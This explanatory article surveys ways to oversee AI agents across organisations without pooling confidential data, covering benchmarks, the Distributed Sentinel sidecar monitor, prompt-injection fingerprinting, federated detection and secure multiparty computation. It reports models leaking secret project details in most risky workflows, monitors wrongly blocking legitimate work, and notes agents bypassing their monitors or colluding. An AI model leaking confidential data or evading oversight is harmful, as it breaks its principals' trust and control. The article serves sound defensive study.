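# Overseeing AI agents across organisations without pooling confidential data

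## Why can a violation go unseen when every organisation checks its own agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a step, carries it out with tools such as e-mail or a database, observes the outcome and goes on to the next step. Companies now use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and one agent's output often becomes the input of another agent in a different department or firm. Overseeing these agents requires a checker, which may be a compliance officer, a regulator or a piece of software, to decide whether they kept to a policy. A policy is a rule about what agents may do, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending certain data outside. The facts a checker needs are often in several silos, each a body of records that one organisation or department holds and is not allowed or not willing to hand over.

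Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary company whose research department is working on a secret project, Titan, under a non-disclosure agreement. The department's agent makes a routine entry in an internal log, noting that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. The marketing agent receives the log and, because it is instructed to keep customers informed, writes them an email about recent improvements, including those to Titan. Marketing's own records don't mark "Titan" as a name that must never leave the company, and a language model relying on general knowledge will infer only that fixing bugs is good news.

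Nobody attacked either agent, and neither one disobeyed its instructions. Wu and Gong call this a context-fragmented violation, and they define it by two conditions. Write *G*ᵢ for the records available to agent *i*, and *G* for the union of all such records, which nobody ever actually assembles. A sequence of actions is a context-fragmented violation if

- every action in it passes the check against the records of the agent that performs it (*G*ᵢ), and
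- the sequence as a whole fails the check against *G*.

The definition assumes that some policy applies to the whole. Within one company, the company sets that policy. Between companies, it has to come from a contract, a law or the rules of a shared platform, and no participant can enforce it alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, that interactions between agents can produce failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach".

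### Why a better local checker does not help

Wu and Gong argue that giving marketing a cleverer checker would not be enough. They compare the company with a second one in which marketing has the same log entry, the same draft e-mail and the same records. The only difference is that Titan is a public product in the second company, and marketing's records don't show this. A checker that reads only those records receives the same input in both companies, so it must treat both the same way, however clever it is. If it lets the e-mail go, it misses the breach in the first company, and if it stops the e-mail, it blocks a harmless message in the second.

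The argument is sound, but it applies only where a violation has a harmless twin, meaning a harmless action that looks the same to the local checker. Where no plausible twin exists, as when an agent copies a customer list to somebody's personal cloud drive, a local checker can often guess correctly that something is wrong. The argument also doesn't show how often twins occur in practice. Where they do occur, a local checker can't be reliable, because it can only reduce missed breaches by raising more false alarms, or the reverse.

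Rewording makes the guess harder. Wu and Gong trace a sentence about a critical bug in "Project Titan authentication" as one model turns it into an issue in a "flagship project" and another into "improved login security". A search for "Titan" finds nothing in the final wording, although the information still comes from the secret project. They use the term "semantic laundering" for this process, in which information loses its restrictions as it is reworded.

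A separate team, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), measured the trade-off in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. They split data among several agents so that no single agent could give away anything sensitive. For example, one agent might know customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims, but their combined answers reveal that a particular man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring himself for one. Across 119 scenarios, agents that only reasoned step by step before answering blocked as few as 31–39% of the sensitive queries, depending on the model. When each agent tried on its own to guess the questioner's aim, blocking rose to 89–97%, but the success rate of harmless requests fell to 53–62%. When the agents instead shared their histories of questions and answers and any one of them could veto, they blocked 86–90% of the sensitive queries and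 66–70% of the harmless requests still succeeded. Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan in advance, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday risk. Still, sharing information gave nearly the same protection and let more harmless requests succeed, as one would expect from the argument about twins.

Privacy limits set separately for each agent have a similar problem. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a chain of agents, each with some sensitive data *S*ᵢ and an output *O*ᵢ. It limits how much each output reveals about that agent's own data by requiring *I*(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ) ≤ *ε*ᵢ, where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Every agent can stay within its limit while the chain as a whole leaks significantly more, because later agents reuse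 and transform earlier outputs.

### What happened when eight models tried it

To test how actual models behave, Wu and Gong wrote 200 workflows for a simulated company with 17 agents in 7 domains, such as finance, human resources and engineering. In 160 of the workflows, finishing the task breaks a policy. The other 40 look similar but are legitimate. Each agent's instructions contain only the policies that people in its department would know. For example, the human-resources agent's instructions include the rule that salaries are confidential, while the engineering agent's instructions include no human-resources or finance rules. No file or tool response carries a warning label.

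Wu and Gong ran eight models, all current in early 2026, and counted how many of the 160 risky workflows each one went through with. Claude Opus 4.6 went through with 13.8% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 around 22%, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a little above 40%. The three GPT-5.4 models went through with between 83.8% and 97.5%. Ability does not explain the order, since GPT-5.4 was a frontier model and GPT-4.1 an older one. Wu and Gong attribute it to how each vendor trains its models to be cautious, and they point out that caution reduces the number of tasks completed. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more often than the other models, but it had no more access to the hidden facts than they did.

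For contrast, they wrote a simple program with nine fixed rules and gave it full information on how sensitive each type of data was, which department owned it, and who was allowed to send what to whom. It agreed with the benchmark's labels in 197 of the 200 cases. The agreement is not very surprising, since the same people wrote the rules and the labels, but it suggests that these cases are easy for anyone who has all the facts.

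These percentages are weak evidence. The same team built both the benchmark, partly from templates, and the product-like system it tests. Many of the violations also seem to be detectable from a single action. A language model that judged actions one at a time, with no view into other departments, caught 74% of the violations without a false alarm, which is hard to reconcile with a definition under which every action looks fine locally. The published category rates also don't match the headline figures. Weighted by number of cases, they average about 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with a headline figure of 13.8%, and about 19% for GPT-4.1, compared with 40.6%.

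The figures are weakest for separate organisations. Only 10 of the 160 risky workflows send data outside an organisation, to a partner or a competitor. Wu and Gong give results on these 10 for five models, of which four committed no violations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed one. Perhaps an outside recipient makes the risk easier for a model to detect. The study is evidence about departments inside one company, and the case for worrying about separate companies depends mostly on the argument about twins.

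A companion paper, *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), gives further reason to doubt the rates. It tested single agents on requests such as sharing an onboarding folder with a new engineer, where one innocent-looking file in the folder is restricted to human resources and management. Five models each broke policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases, according to labels that people had reviewed one by one. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, therefore failed at least 90% of the time on this test but 13.8% of the time on the other, though both hide the decisive fact. The evidence still supports the modest claim that models lacking a policy-relevant fact do commit such violations, at rates that depend heavily on how the test is written.

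### Why not put everything in one log?

When no checker sees everything, the obvious remedy is for every organisation to send its agents' records to one pooled log, which someone would search for breaches. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already proposed activity logs, along with agent identifiers and real-time monitoring, and discussed what these measures would mean for privacy and the concentration of power.

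Privacy law is one obstacle to keeping a shared log. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) allows the collection of personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and bars further processing incompatible with those purposes. It also requires data minimisation, which means holding no more data than the purpose requires. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading firm whose risk agent must confirm that a client's order is below a limit. The agent needs only a yes or no, not the amount. If it receives the amount and the system logs it, the log becomes what Gopalakrishna calls a "shadow database". The regulation doesn't forbid a shared log outright, but whoever keeps one has to justify what is in it. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*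 (2026) notes that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

Organisations also have secrets that no privacy law covers. *Privacy-Enhancing Cryptography to Complement Differential Privacy*, a blog post by Brandão and Peralta, opens with the owner of a latte stand who wants to know whether a supplier is overcharging. The owner is happy to join a study of average prices but doesn't want to give anyone the stand's raw expenses. Larger firms have better reasons for the same reluctance. The problem also arises inside a single company. The research department could prevent the Titan e-mail by sending marketing a list of all its secret projects, but the list itself would then have to be kept secret.

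The last objection is that a single store of logs could be hacked. Brandão and Peralta speak of a "potentially hackable curator", and two incidents in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the risk. Warp, whose software lets developers direct coding agents, disclosed that an attack on one of its vendors had exposed agent logs and telemetry. Its chief executive estimated that roughly 1% of users might be affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026); with at least 800,000 users, that would be some 8,000 people. In the same month, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a leak at an AI service that included business documents as well as private chats. These incidents do not prove that a pooled log would be easier to break into than many separate ones, and it might well be better protected, but a successful break-in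 would expose every participant at once.

### Four ways to check without pooling

The argument about twins shows that marketing's checker needs some information from the research department, but not that it needs the department's records. In the Titan case, a single "no" would be enough. Much of the work on this problem therefore concerns predicates, which are policy questions with a yes or no answer, such as "is this amount at most the limit?" Four families of methods try to answer such questions while leaving the data where they are.

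In a **federated check**, each party checks its own data and sends out only a verdict, a label, a fingerprint (a short code computed from a record) or an update to a shared model. For example, in Wu and Gong's system, Distributed Sentinel, marketing's software queries the research department's software to find out whether material on Titan may be shared externally, and receives a yes or no.

**Secure multiparty computation (MPC)** lets several parties compute a joint result by exchanging messages according to a protocol, without showing one another their inputs. It aims to do the job of a trusted intermediary who collects everyone's data, announces the answer and forgets the rest, without needing one. Private set intersection (PSI), a specialised form of MPC, finds the entries that several private lists share. Two hospitals could use it to learn which patients they have in common without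 learning anything about the others.

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover with a true statement should practically always succeed (completeness), and a dishonest prover with a false statement should practically never succeed (soundness). The statement usually concerns a commitment, which is a sealed value that its owner can't change later and others can't read until it is opened. The trading firm can therefore seal the amount of an order and then prove that the sealed amount is under the limit.

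**Trusted execution environments (TEEs).** A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter the code and data inside. A checker in a TEE could read everyone's records and reveal only its verdict. To confirm that the right checker is running, the parties rely on attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program in the TEE. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, argue for hardware, reasoning that someone with enough control over the machine, such as a compromised cloud operator, can bypass software-only protections.

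All four can keep the records hidden and still reveal information through the answer. If two people compute their average salary with MPC, each can work out the other's salary from the result. Differential privacy addresses this part of the problem by adding noise to an output, which mathematically limits what the output reveals about any one record. In an example from Brandão and Peralta, a hospital with 123 patients in some category reports 119.5.

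### Curious parties, cheating parties and false records

The guarantees of these methods depend on how badly the participants may behave. An honest party follows the protocol and does not try to learn anything more. A curious, or "semi-honest", party also follows the protocol, but studies every message it receives to learn what it can about the others. A cheating, or "malicious", party departs from the protocol whenever that helps it, for instance by sending a made-up message. A "covert" party falls between curious and cheating: it is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. This may be the most realistic model of a company with a reputation to lose. Parties can also collude, which means they cooperate when the protocol's security assumes that they act separately.

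Methods that are safe against curious parties can fail completely against cheats, so it matters which kind a paper assumes. Wu and Gong assume that no attacker has compromised the agents. Gopalakrishna assumes that an attacker can take over the language model of the agent that has to prove its compliance, but not the service that verifies the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs can strengthen an existing protocol. NIST, the US standards institute, lists proving correct behaviour in other protocols, including MPC, among their uses. Oversight methods can't easily ignore cheating, because the organisation being checked often runs the check itself.

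Calling a check "secure" tends to blur three separate questions: who sees the data, whether the parties computed the check correctly, and whether the inputs were true. Suppose the trading firm proves in zero knowledge that an order is below the limit. Nobody else sees the amount, and the proof guarantees that the committed number is below the limit, but not that this number is the amount of the actual order. Gopalakrishna considers source integrity (assurance that the data fed into a check are the true records of the system they are said to come from) a more serious limitation than the computing resources that proofs require. MPC has the same gap, since nothing in the basic protocol stops a participant from entering a false salary. Inputs can also be wrong by mistake. If someone in the research department forgot to enter Titan in the register of secret projects, a check of that register would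 approve the marketing e-mail, however well the cryptography worked.

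## Can each organisation run its own check and share only the verdict?

Distributed Sentinel, the system Wu and Gong built to ask another department yes-or-no questions, uses fairly ordinary software. It places a small program, called a sidecar, beside each agent. Every message the agent sends or receives passes through the sidecar, as does every tool call.

### A label that travels with the message

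When an agent sends a message, its sidecar attaches a label with four parts:

- an identifier for the record that the message draws on,
- a row of bits that marks sensitivity categories, such as "under a non-disclosure agreement",
- the restrictions that apply, such as "the audience may not be external", and
- a digital signature, which shows that the label came from the department it names and that nobody has altered it.

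The label points to a record in the sender's silo without containing it. Wu and Gong replay the Titan case like this:

1. The research agent writes that it has fixed a bug in Titan's authentication module.
2. Its sidecar recognises Titan in the department's records and attaches a label.
3. The marketing agent receives the message and drafts an e-mail to customers.
4. Marketing's sidecar intercepts the command to send the e-mail and notes that the audience is external.
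5. It sends the research department's sidecar a query: does this record permit an external audience?
6. The research department's sidecar returns "false".
7. Marketing's sidecar blocks the e-mail and logs the attempt.

The label depends on where information came from, not how it is worded, so semantic laundering should not remove it. When an agent combines material from several sources, the result takes on all their restrictions. This tends to block more than necessary, since a text can keep Titan's label after it stops revealing anything about Titan. Before sending any query, the sidecar also tests the action on a copy of its own department's records to see whether the result would break a local rule.

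Wu and Gong prove that no violation gets through if every rule is written down in some department's records and every relevant label reaches the sidecar that has to decide. The second condition is difficult to meet because a language model has to work out which records a piece of free text refers to. In a test of 20 phrases, GPT-5 mini identified both the type of data and the recipient correctly in 75% of cases, but in only 62% for paraphrased references. For example, it took "comp data" to mean salary data instead of compensation bands. Rewording can therefore still defeat the system when the text is labelled, even if it can't remove a label afterwards.

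The answer to a query is one bit, but marketing's side learns more than that. In the Titan replay, the label itself carries the non-disclosure mark and the restriction on audience. Wu and Gong describe labels as encrypted, yet the receiving sidecar must read at least the identifier to send its query to the right place. They also report that users liked the explanations for blocked actions, which took the form "blocked because entity X from department Y has constraint Z", but such an explanation gives away much of what the one-bit answer was supposed to protect. The research department also learns from the query what marketing is about to do. Inside one company this hardly matters, but two competing firms might object. An organisation that sends repeated queries can also combine many one-bit answers to infer what the underlying records contain.

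For more sensitive settings, Wu and Gong offer three optional modes. In the first, the answering sidecar adds a zero-knowledge proof that it computed the answer correctly from its records. The proof takes about 45 milliseconds to produce and 2 to verify. They recommend this mode between organisations when "even boolean leakage is unacceptable". But the recipient still learns the yes or no, so the proof only protects against a wrongly computed answer. The second mode uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data. It lets one side learn, in roughly 20 milliseconds, how many items in a message fall under a non-disclosure agreement without learning which ones. The third runs the sidecars in TEEs and adds less than 5 milliseconds.

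### How many harmless actions does it stop?

Wu and Gong tested the system on the same 160 risky and 40 legitimate workflows as the eight models. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blocked workflows that really were violations) and recall (the share of violations that the system blocked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Distributed Sentinel scored 0.95, compared with 0.85 for GPT-5.4 judging single actions and 0.65 for a set of keyword rules. Labels and queries between departments both appear to be essential, since removing either lowered Distributed Sentinel's score below that of the keyword rules, to 0.53 without labels and 0.62 without queries.

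The F1 score obscures how much legitimate work Distributed Sentinel blocked. Wu and Gong do not report this directly, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The recall rates for the nine categories of violation add up to 154 blocked violations out of 160. With a precision of 0.93, the system must have blocked about 166 workflows, so about 12 of them were legitimate. The accuracy of 0.92 implies about 16 errors. Six were missed violations, so about 10 were false alarms. Allowing for rounding, 11 false alarms fit both figures, which means the system blocked more than a quarter of the legitimate workflows.

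| Checker | Violations blocked (of 160) | Legitimate workflows blocked (of 40) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 77 | 0 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 judging single actions | 118 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Distributed Sentinel | 154 | about 11 | 0.95 |
| Blocking everything | 160 | 40 | 0.89 |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. Because four fifths of the workflows are violations, a program that blocked everything would have an F1 score of 0.89, higher than GPT-5.4's. Blocking more actions tends to raise F1 on such a test, so the ranking could easily be different in a real office, where nearly all actions are legitimate.

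The result was worse in a second experiment, where the system had to work from text an agent had written and a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters identified the data involved. The reported precision of 0.883 and recall of 0.944 imply that the system blocked about 20 of the 40 legitimate workflows, compared with about 13 when GPT-5.4-mini did the same job. Wu and Gong prefer the small model because, by their count, the system missed only 2.9% of violations with it, fewer than with any of the four larger models. But for those four, the reported miss rate equals one minus the recall. The same calculation gives 5.6% for the small model, which would make it the worst of the five.

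In a user study, by contrast, 24 security engineers, developers and compliance officers estimated that the system would block fewer than 2% of legitimate operations. They based this on 50 of its decisions, which included no clear false alarms (30 were correct blocks, 10 were correct approvals and 10 were ambiguous). The 40 legitimate workflows resemble violations, so the false alarm rate for everyday work is probably well below a quarter, but nobody has measured it. Even a 2% rate would mean 200 wrongly stopped actions in every 10,000 legitimate ones, and somebody would have to review them.

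It is also unclear how much of the score comes from the exchange between departments. Wu and Gong print an excerpt of the code that decides whether to block a workflow. The excerpt contains hand-written rules, including one for side-channel cases (in which someone infers a secret from harmless-looking signals) and one for risky combinations of data, but no query to another department. Side-channel cases account for 20 of the 42 violations that GPT-5.4 missed, so the side-channel rule could explain a good part of the difference.

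Speed is less of a concern. A check takes about 106 milliseconds, while an agent typically needs between half a second and two seconds to write a response. Of the 106 milliseconds, 90 are spent working out what the text refers to and 16 on the check itself, including 6 for the query to the other department. Queries between distant companies would presumably take longer.

All of this assumes that the sidecars are honest and that agents can't bypass them. Wu and Gong's list of ways the system can fail includes agents bypassing their sidecars and compromised agents colluding.

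### Recognising an attack that another service has already seen

Distributed Sentinel works only if somebody has recorded in advance that Titan is secret. In other cases the decisive fact emerges later, when one organisation discovers an attack and others want to know whether they have suffered the same one. The attack might be a prompt injection, in which an attacker's text contains instructions that a language model follows as though they came from a legitimate user. Sending the text to other organisations would warn them, but it may contain personal data, especially if the detector has flagged an innocent user's message.

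*BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a system for this problem at Microsoft, whose AI services are not allowed to pass users' prompts to one another. A service that detects a suspicious prompt turns it into a fingerprint in four steps.

1. **Redaction.** Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders, so that "John Smith" becomes "[PERSON]".
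2. **Embedding.** A language model converts the redacted text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the main experiments. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Reduction to bits.** Each positive number becomes 1 and every other number becomes 0. This discards the size of the numbers and keeps only their signs.
4. **Random flips.** The system keeps each bit with probability *p* = e^α / (e^α + 1) and flips it otherwise. A smaller α means more noise.

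The service then sends the fingerprint to the other services, which have fingerprinted their own logs in the same way. They count the positions where two fingerprints differ and treat a small enough number as a match. Two unrelated random fingerprints of 768 bits differ in about 384 positions. The other services report only the number of matches.

With α = 2, the system flips each bit with a probability of 12%, or about 92 of the 768 bits. Gill and colleagues tested whether the system could match attacks with their paraphrases at this setting. It achieved an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method that relies more on the exact words. When the attacker had replaced only a few words, both methods were nearly perfect. However, the negative examples were rather easy, because each paired two harmless prompts on unrelated subjects. A harmless question about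 prompt injection would be a harder test, because it might resemble an attack.

For a more realistic trial, Gill and colleagues hid the attacks in a log of 100,000 entries, mostly real chatbot conversations. When they searched the log for each attack, the right entry came first 79.2% of the time and appeared among the first five 92.9% of the time. With ordinary embeddings, which have no privacy protection, the figures were 85.3% and 96.5%. The loss in accuracy is modest, and the search ran 38 times faster because comparing bits takes little computation. But every attack in this trial had a match in the log, so the result doesn't show how many false matches a service would get when the log contained no match.

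It is harder to say how much privacy the fingerprint provides. The parameter α is a differential privacy budget, which Gill and colleagues define for each bit separately. Changing one original bit can change the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^α, which is about 7.4 when α = 2. But prompts differ in many bits, and the factors multiply. If the fingerprints of two prompts differ in *k* bits before noise is added, the limit for the whole fingerprint is e^(*k*α). With *k* = 100 and α = 2, that is e^200, which is so large that the formal guarantee puts practically no limit on an observer's ability to tell the two prompts apart. Lowering α adds noise, which quickly makes the system less useful. At α = 1, the right entry came first only 44% of the time in a log of 50,000 entries.

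Even with a weak guarantee, redaction and the loss of all the magnitudes may make the prompt very difficult to recover. Gill and colleagues did not test this, however, and they leave the choice of α to each organisation's privacy team. Their system is a convincing way to find related attacks, but the claim that its fingerprints are safe to share still needs evidence.

### Training a shared detector

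Both systems pass on something that one party already knows. Federated learning goes further and lets several parties train a detector together, so that each can recognise problems that only the others have met. A coordinator sends every party a copy of the same model. Each party trains its copy on its own records, which stay where they are, and sends back the resulting parameter changes. The coordinator averages these changes, sends out the updated model and starts another round.

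The best recent figures come from finance. The chip maker NVIDIA, working with three large banks and a security firm, simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial payments each (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*). About one payment in 200 was fraudulent, and no bank's training data included all four types of fraud. Detectors that each bank trained alone reached a mean F1 score of 0.643. Federated training raised it to 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a detector trained on the pooled data. The gain came largely from types of fraud missing from a bank's own training data. The international payments network Swift (2025) reported that, in an experiment with 13 financial institutions and ten million artificial transactions, a federated model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on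 one institution's data.

Roth and colleagues also added differential privacy for individual payments, where a lower ε means stronger protection. After 100 rounds, the F1 score was 0.920 without this protection, 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1. These results are probably optimistic, because the frauds followed simple rules, such as a large payment from an account a few hours old, and the study assumed that every participant was honest. A participant that sent corrupted updates could damage the detector for everyone.

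There is much less evidence on AI systems themselves. *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning* (2025) describes a detector trained across three parties that classified all 102 test prompts correctly. A detector trained on the pooled prompts also made no mistakes, so the test was too easy to show whether federated training reduces accuracy.

Model updates can also reveal more than the parties intend. *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators* (Röder, Babu and Schleif, 2026) simulated ten organisations whose network traffic contained fragments of 13 botnet attacks. The coordinator grouped the organisations using only the similarity of their updates. At best, the grouping scored 0.97 for agreement with the true pattern of attacks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ordinary federated learning reached this score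 without the special training step designed to make the attacks visible in the updates. On a second dataset the score was only 0.58 and varied widely between runs, and the detectors themselves were poor, with F1 scores around 0.5.

An overseer might welcome such a grouping, because it shows which organisations face the same attacker without any of them disclosing its evidence. For the organisations, though, the grouping is a leak. Secure aggregation, a form of MPC that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, would prevent the leak but also make the grouping impossible.

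Plain federated learning has a more basic weakness when the evidence for a single violation lies in several silos. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, each fraudulent payment looked suspicious on its own. Money laundering is closer to a context-fragmented violation, because each transfer may look normal and the pattern, such as a circle of payments through several banks, appears only when someone connects them. Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, divided artificial payments among up to 32 silos. As the number of silos grew, the F1 score fell towards zero both for detectors trained separately and for federated training that ignored payments between silos, since averaging the models could not restore connections missing from the training data.

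Most of the loss was avoidable. A payment between two banks appears in the books of both, so each bank knows something about the other's customers. Losavio and colleagues had each bank build a rough profile of each outside account from its own records of payments to and from that account. With four silos, this typically raised the F1 score by 0.275 compared with ignoring payments between silos, and most of that gain remained with 32 silos. Sharing the numbers of incoming and outgoing payments for each outside account often helped further.

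The banks could also exchange the detector's internal description of an account, but in a separate experiment, even enough noise for a weak formal privacy guarantee wiped out the advantage of sharing these descriptions. A simple count of payments did much better, keeping most of its benefit at ε = 0.1, a strict setting, although that figure covers a single release and not the model updates. A count is not enough for some patterns. For example, the payment that closes a circle may be between two other banks, and then a bank needs to learn about that particular payment.

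## Can the parties compute a joint check on data that none of them reveals?

Some violations can be detected only by combining individual records from several silos. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) can do this, while federated checks mostly cannot. Many MPC protocols use secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that individually reveal nothing about it.

### Adding up figures that nobody shows

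Suppose three firms use the same purchasing agent, and their contract limits its total spending to 100. The agent has spent 40 at firm A, 35 at firm B and 50 at firm C. Each figure is well under the limit, so three local checks find nothing wrong, although the total is 125. The firms can work out the total as follows:

1. Each firm splits its figure into three shares. It picks two of them at random between 0 and 999 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its figure modulo 1,000, which means that only the last three digits count. Firm A, for example, splits 40 into 812, 377 and 851, which add up to 2,040.
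2. Each firm keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two firms.
3. Each firm adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the subtotal, again modulo 1,000.
4. The three subtotals add up to the total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's figure | 812 | 377 | 851 | 40 |
| Shares of B's figure | 290 | 604 | 141 | 35 |
| Shares of C's figure | 533 | 968 | 549 | 50 |
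| Subtotal | 635 | 949 | 541 | 125 |

The only share of firm B's figure that firm A receives is 290, which is a random number. The announced subtotals don't reveal B's figure either, because each also contains a share from firm C. But firm A learns the total, and can subtract its own 40 to find that the other two firms spent 85 between them. If A and C told each other their figures, they could work out B's 35 from the total.

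### Why "over the limit" costs more than the total

The contract only requires the firms to find out whether spending is over the limit. They must not announce their subtotals, because that would reveal the total. They still hold shares of the total (635, 949 and 541), and they have to work out together whether the total is greater than 100. No firm can tell from its own share, since a share of 635 is possible whether the total is above or below the limit.

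One way to compare two numbers is to find the first binary digit (bit), from the left, where they differ. *ORQ* (2025), which describes a system for analysing private data, uses the example of 7 and 5, which are 0111 and 0101 in binary. They first differ at the third bit, where 7 has the 1, so 7 is larger. To do this in secret, the parties convert their shares of each number into shares of its individual bits and run the comparison on those.

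This conversion and comparison require two operations on bits. XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ, is a form of addition, so each party can apply it to its own shares without contacting anyone. AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1, is a form of multiplication. The product of two shared numbers includes terms such as A's share of the first number times B's share of the second. Neither firm holds both shares, so they must exchange disguised messages to calculate the product. A comparison needs several such exchanges, while a sum needs no messages between sharing the inputs and announcing the subtotals.

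A comparison also needs random numbers that are related in particular ways, which the parties usually prepare in advance. According to *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), this preparation can take several times, or even dozens of times, as much work as the comparison itself. The paper's protocol leaves this preparation to a "dealer", an outside party that hands out the random numbers and never sees the data. This makes the check faster, but the participants have to trust the dealer not to collude with any of them.

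### Repeating the check after every step

An agent's spending changes with every purchase, so a single check is not enough. In *Sharing The Secret*, Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of three computers for systems that keep running. At each step, the monitored system splits its latest output into shares and sends one to each computer. The computers update a record of what has happened so far, which also exists only as shares, and test whether the system has broken a rule. They reveal only the result, which is one bit per step. The monitored system doesn't learn what the rule is.

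In two of their test cases, a check that mostly added numbers needed less time and data than one that made many comparisons. In the first, the monitor counts two types of employees entering and leaving an office building and checks that there are never more of type B inside than of type A. It adds up four counts for each door and makes one comparison at the end. With 1,000 doors, a check took 0.18 seconds and the computers exchanged about 0.6 megabytes. In the second, a program must never lock or unlock the same lock twice in a row, so the monitor has to test every lock separately. With 1,000 locks, a check took 1.27 seconds and the computers exchanged 3.6 megabytes.

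Both are fast enough for most agents, which typically take about a second to write a response. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, which used a single monitoring computer, needed at least 18 seconds for comparable rules. The speedup comes from splitting the monitor across three computers. The version that Karimi and colleagues tested protects the data only if no two of these computers pool what they hold, and it assumes that all three follow the protocol.

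### Finding entries that several lists share

Many oversight questions are about whether entries match, rather than about amounts. For example, a checker may want to know whether agents at several firms have paid the same account or received messages from the same address. The checker can answer such questions using private set intersection (PSI).

In a common design for two parties, one party has a secret key that turns any entry into a random-looking label. The other party obtains labels for its own entries through a protocol that hides those entries from the key holder. The key holder then sends the labels for its own list, and the other party looks for matches. It learns nothing from labels without a match, because it can't work out which entries they stand for. In *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function*, Ling, Tang and colleagues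 (2026) note that the best protocols of this type compare lists with millions of entries in less than a second. Their own protocol extends the idea to more parties, and a label matches only if the entry is on every party's list.

PSI finds only exact matches, so it works better for account numbers and network addresses than for text, where changing one word of an attack prompt would give it an unrelated label. The fingerprints that Gill and colleagues developed can match reworded text, but they offer much weaker formal privacy.

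Requiring an entry to be on every list is often too strict. If an attacker targets three organisations out of fifty, no entry from the attack would appear in all fifty logs. Over-threshold PSI reveals the entries that appear in at least *t* lists and keeps all others hidden.

### A week of network logs from 54 institutions

The most realistic test of over-threshold PSI concerns attacks on computer networks, not AI agents. For *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025) worked with CANARIE, which provides network services to Canadian research and education institutions. CANARIE's security programme flags outside IP addresses that contact several institutions within a certain time. An earlier study by Zabarah and colleagues found that this simple rule catches 95% of attacks on multiple institutions.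 To apply it, the institutions currently send CANARIE their connection logs unencrypted, though several privacy laws treat IP addresses as personal data.

The protocol replaces the pooled log with an aggregator, a central computer that receives only shares. With a threshold of three, it works like this:

1. The institutions agree on a secret key that the aggregator doesn't have.
2. For every address in its log, an institution uses the key to derive a parabola that has the value 0 at *x* = 0. Any other institution with the same address derives the same parabola.
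3. Each institution has a number, and it sends the aggregator the point on the parabola at that value of *x*.
4. The aggregator takes points from three institutions at a time and calculates the parabola through them. If its value at *x* = 0 is 0, the three points come from the same address.
5. The aggregator tells each institution which of its points matched.

Suppose the parabola for some address is *y* = 2*x* + 3*x*². If institutions 1, 2 and 4 have seen the address, they send the values 5, 16 and 56. Only one parabola passes through these three points, and it equals 0 at *x* = 0. If only institutions 1 and 2 have seen it, countless parabolas pass through their two points, so the aggregator can't recognise a match. The real protocol does the same with very large numbers and modular arithmetic, which makes accidental matches extremely unlikely.

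The aggregator doesn't know which points to try together, and with more than 100,000 addresses per institution, there are far too many combinations to test them all. Arpaci and colleagues solved this by having the institutions sort their points into tables with numbered slots. A given address goes in the same slot at every institution, so the aggregator compares only points in the same slot. Sometimes two different addresses are assigned to one slot and only one is kept. Each institution therefore sends 20 tables with different arrangements, which reduces the chance of missing a match to less than one in a trillion.

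The data came from 54 institutions and covered 1 to 8 November 2023, when the programme collected about eight billion log entries a day. Arpaci and colleagues kept only connections from outside addresses to internal machines and ran the protocol once for each hour of data, with a threshold of three. In an average hour, 33 institutions took part, and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. The aggregator, a server with 80 processor cores, needed 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds in the slowest hour, when 40 institutions took part. The best previous protocol would have needed several days for an average hour's data.

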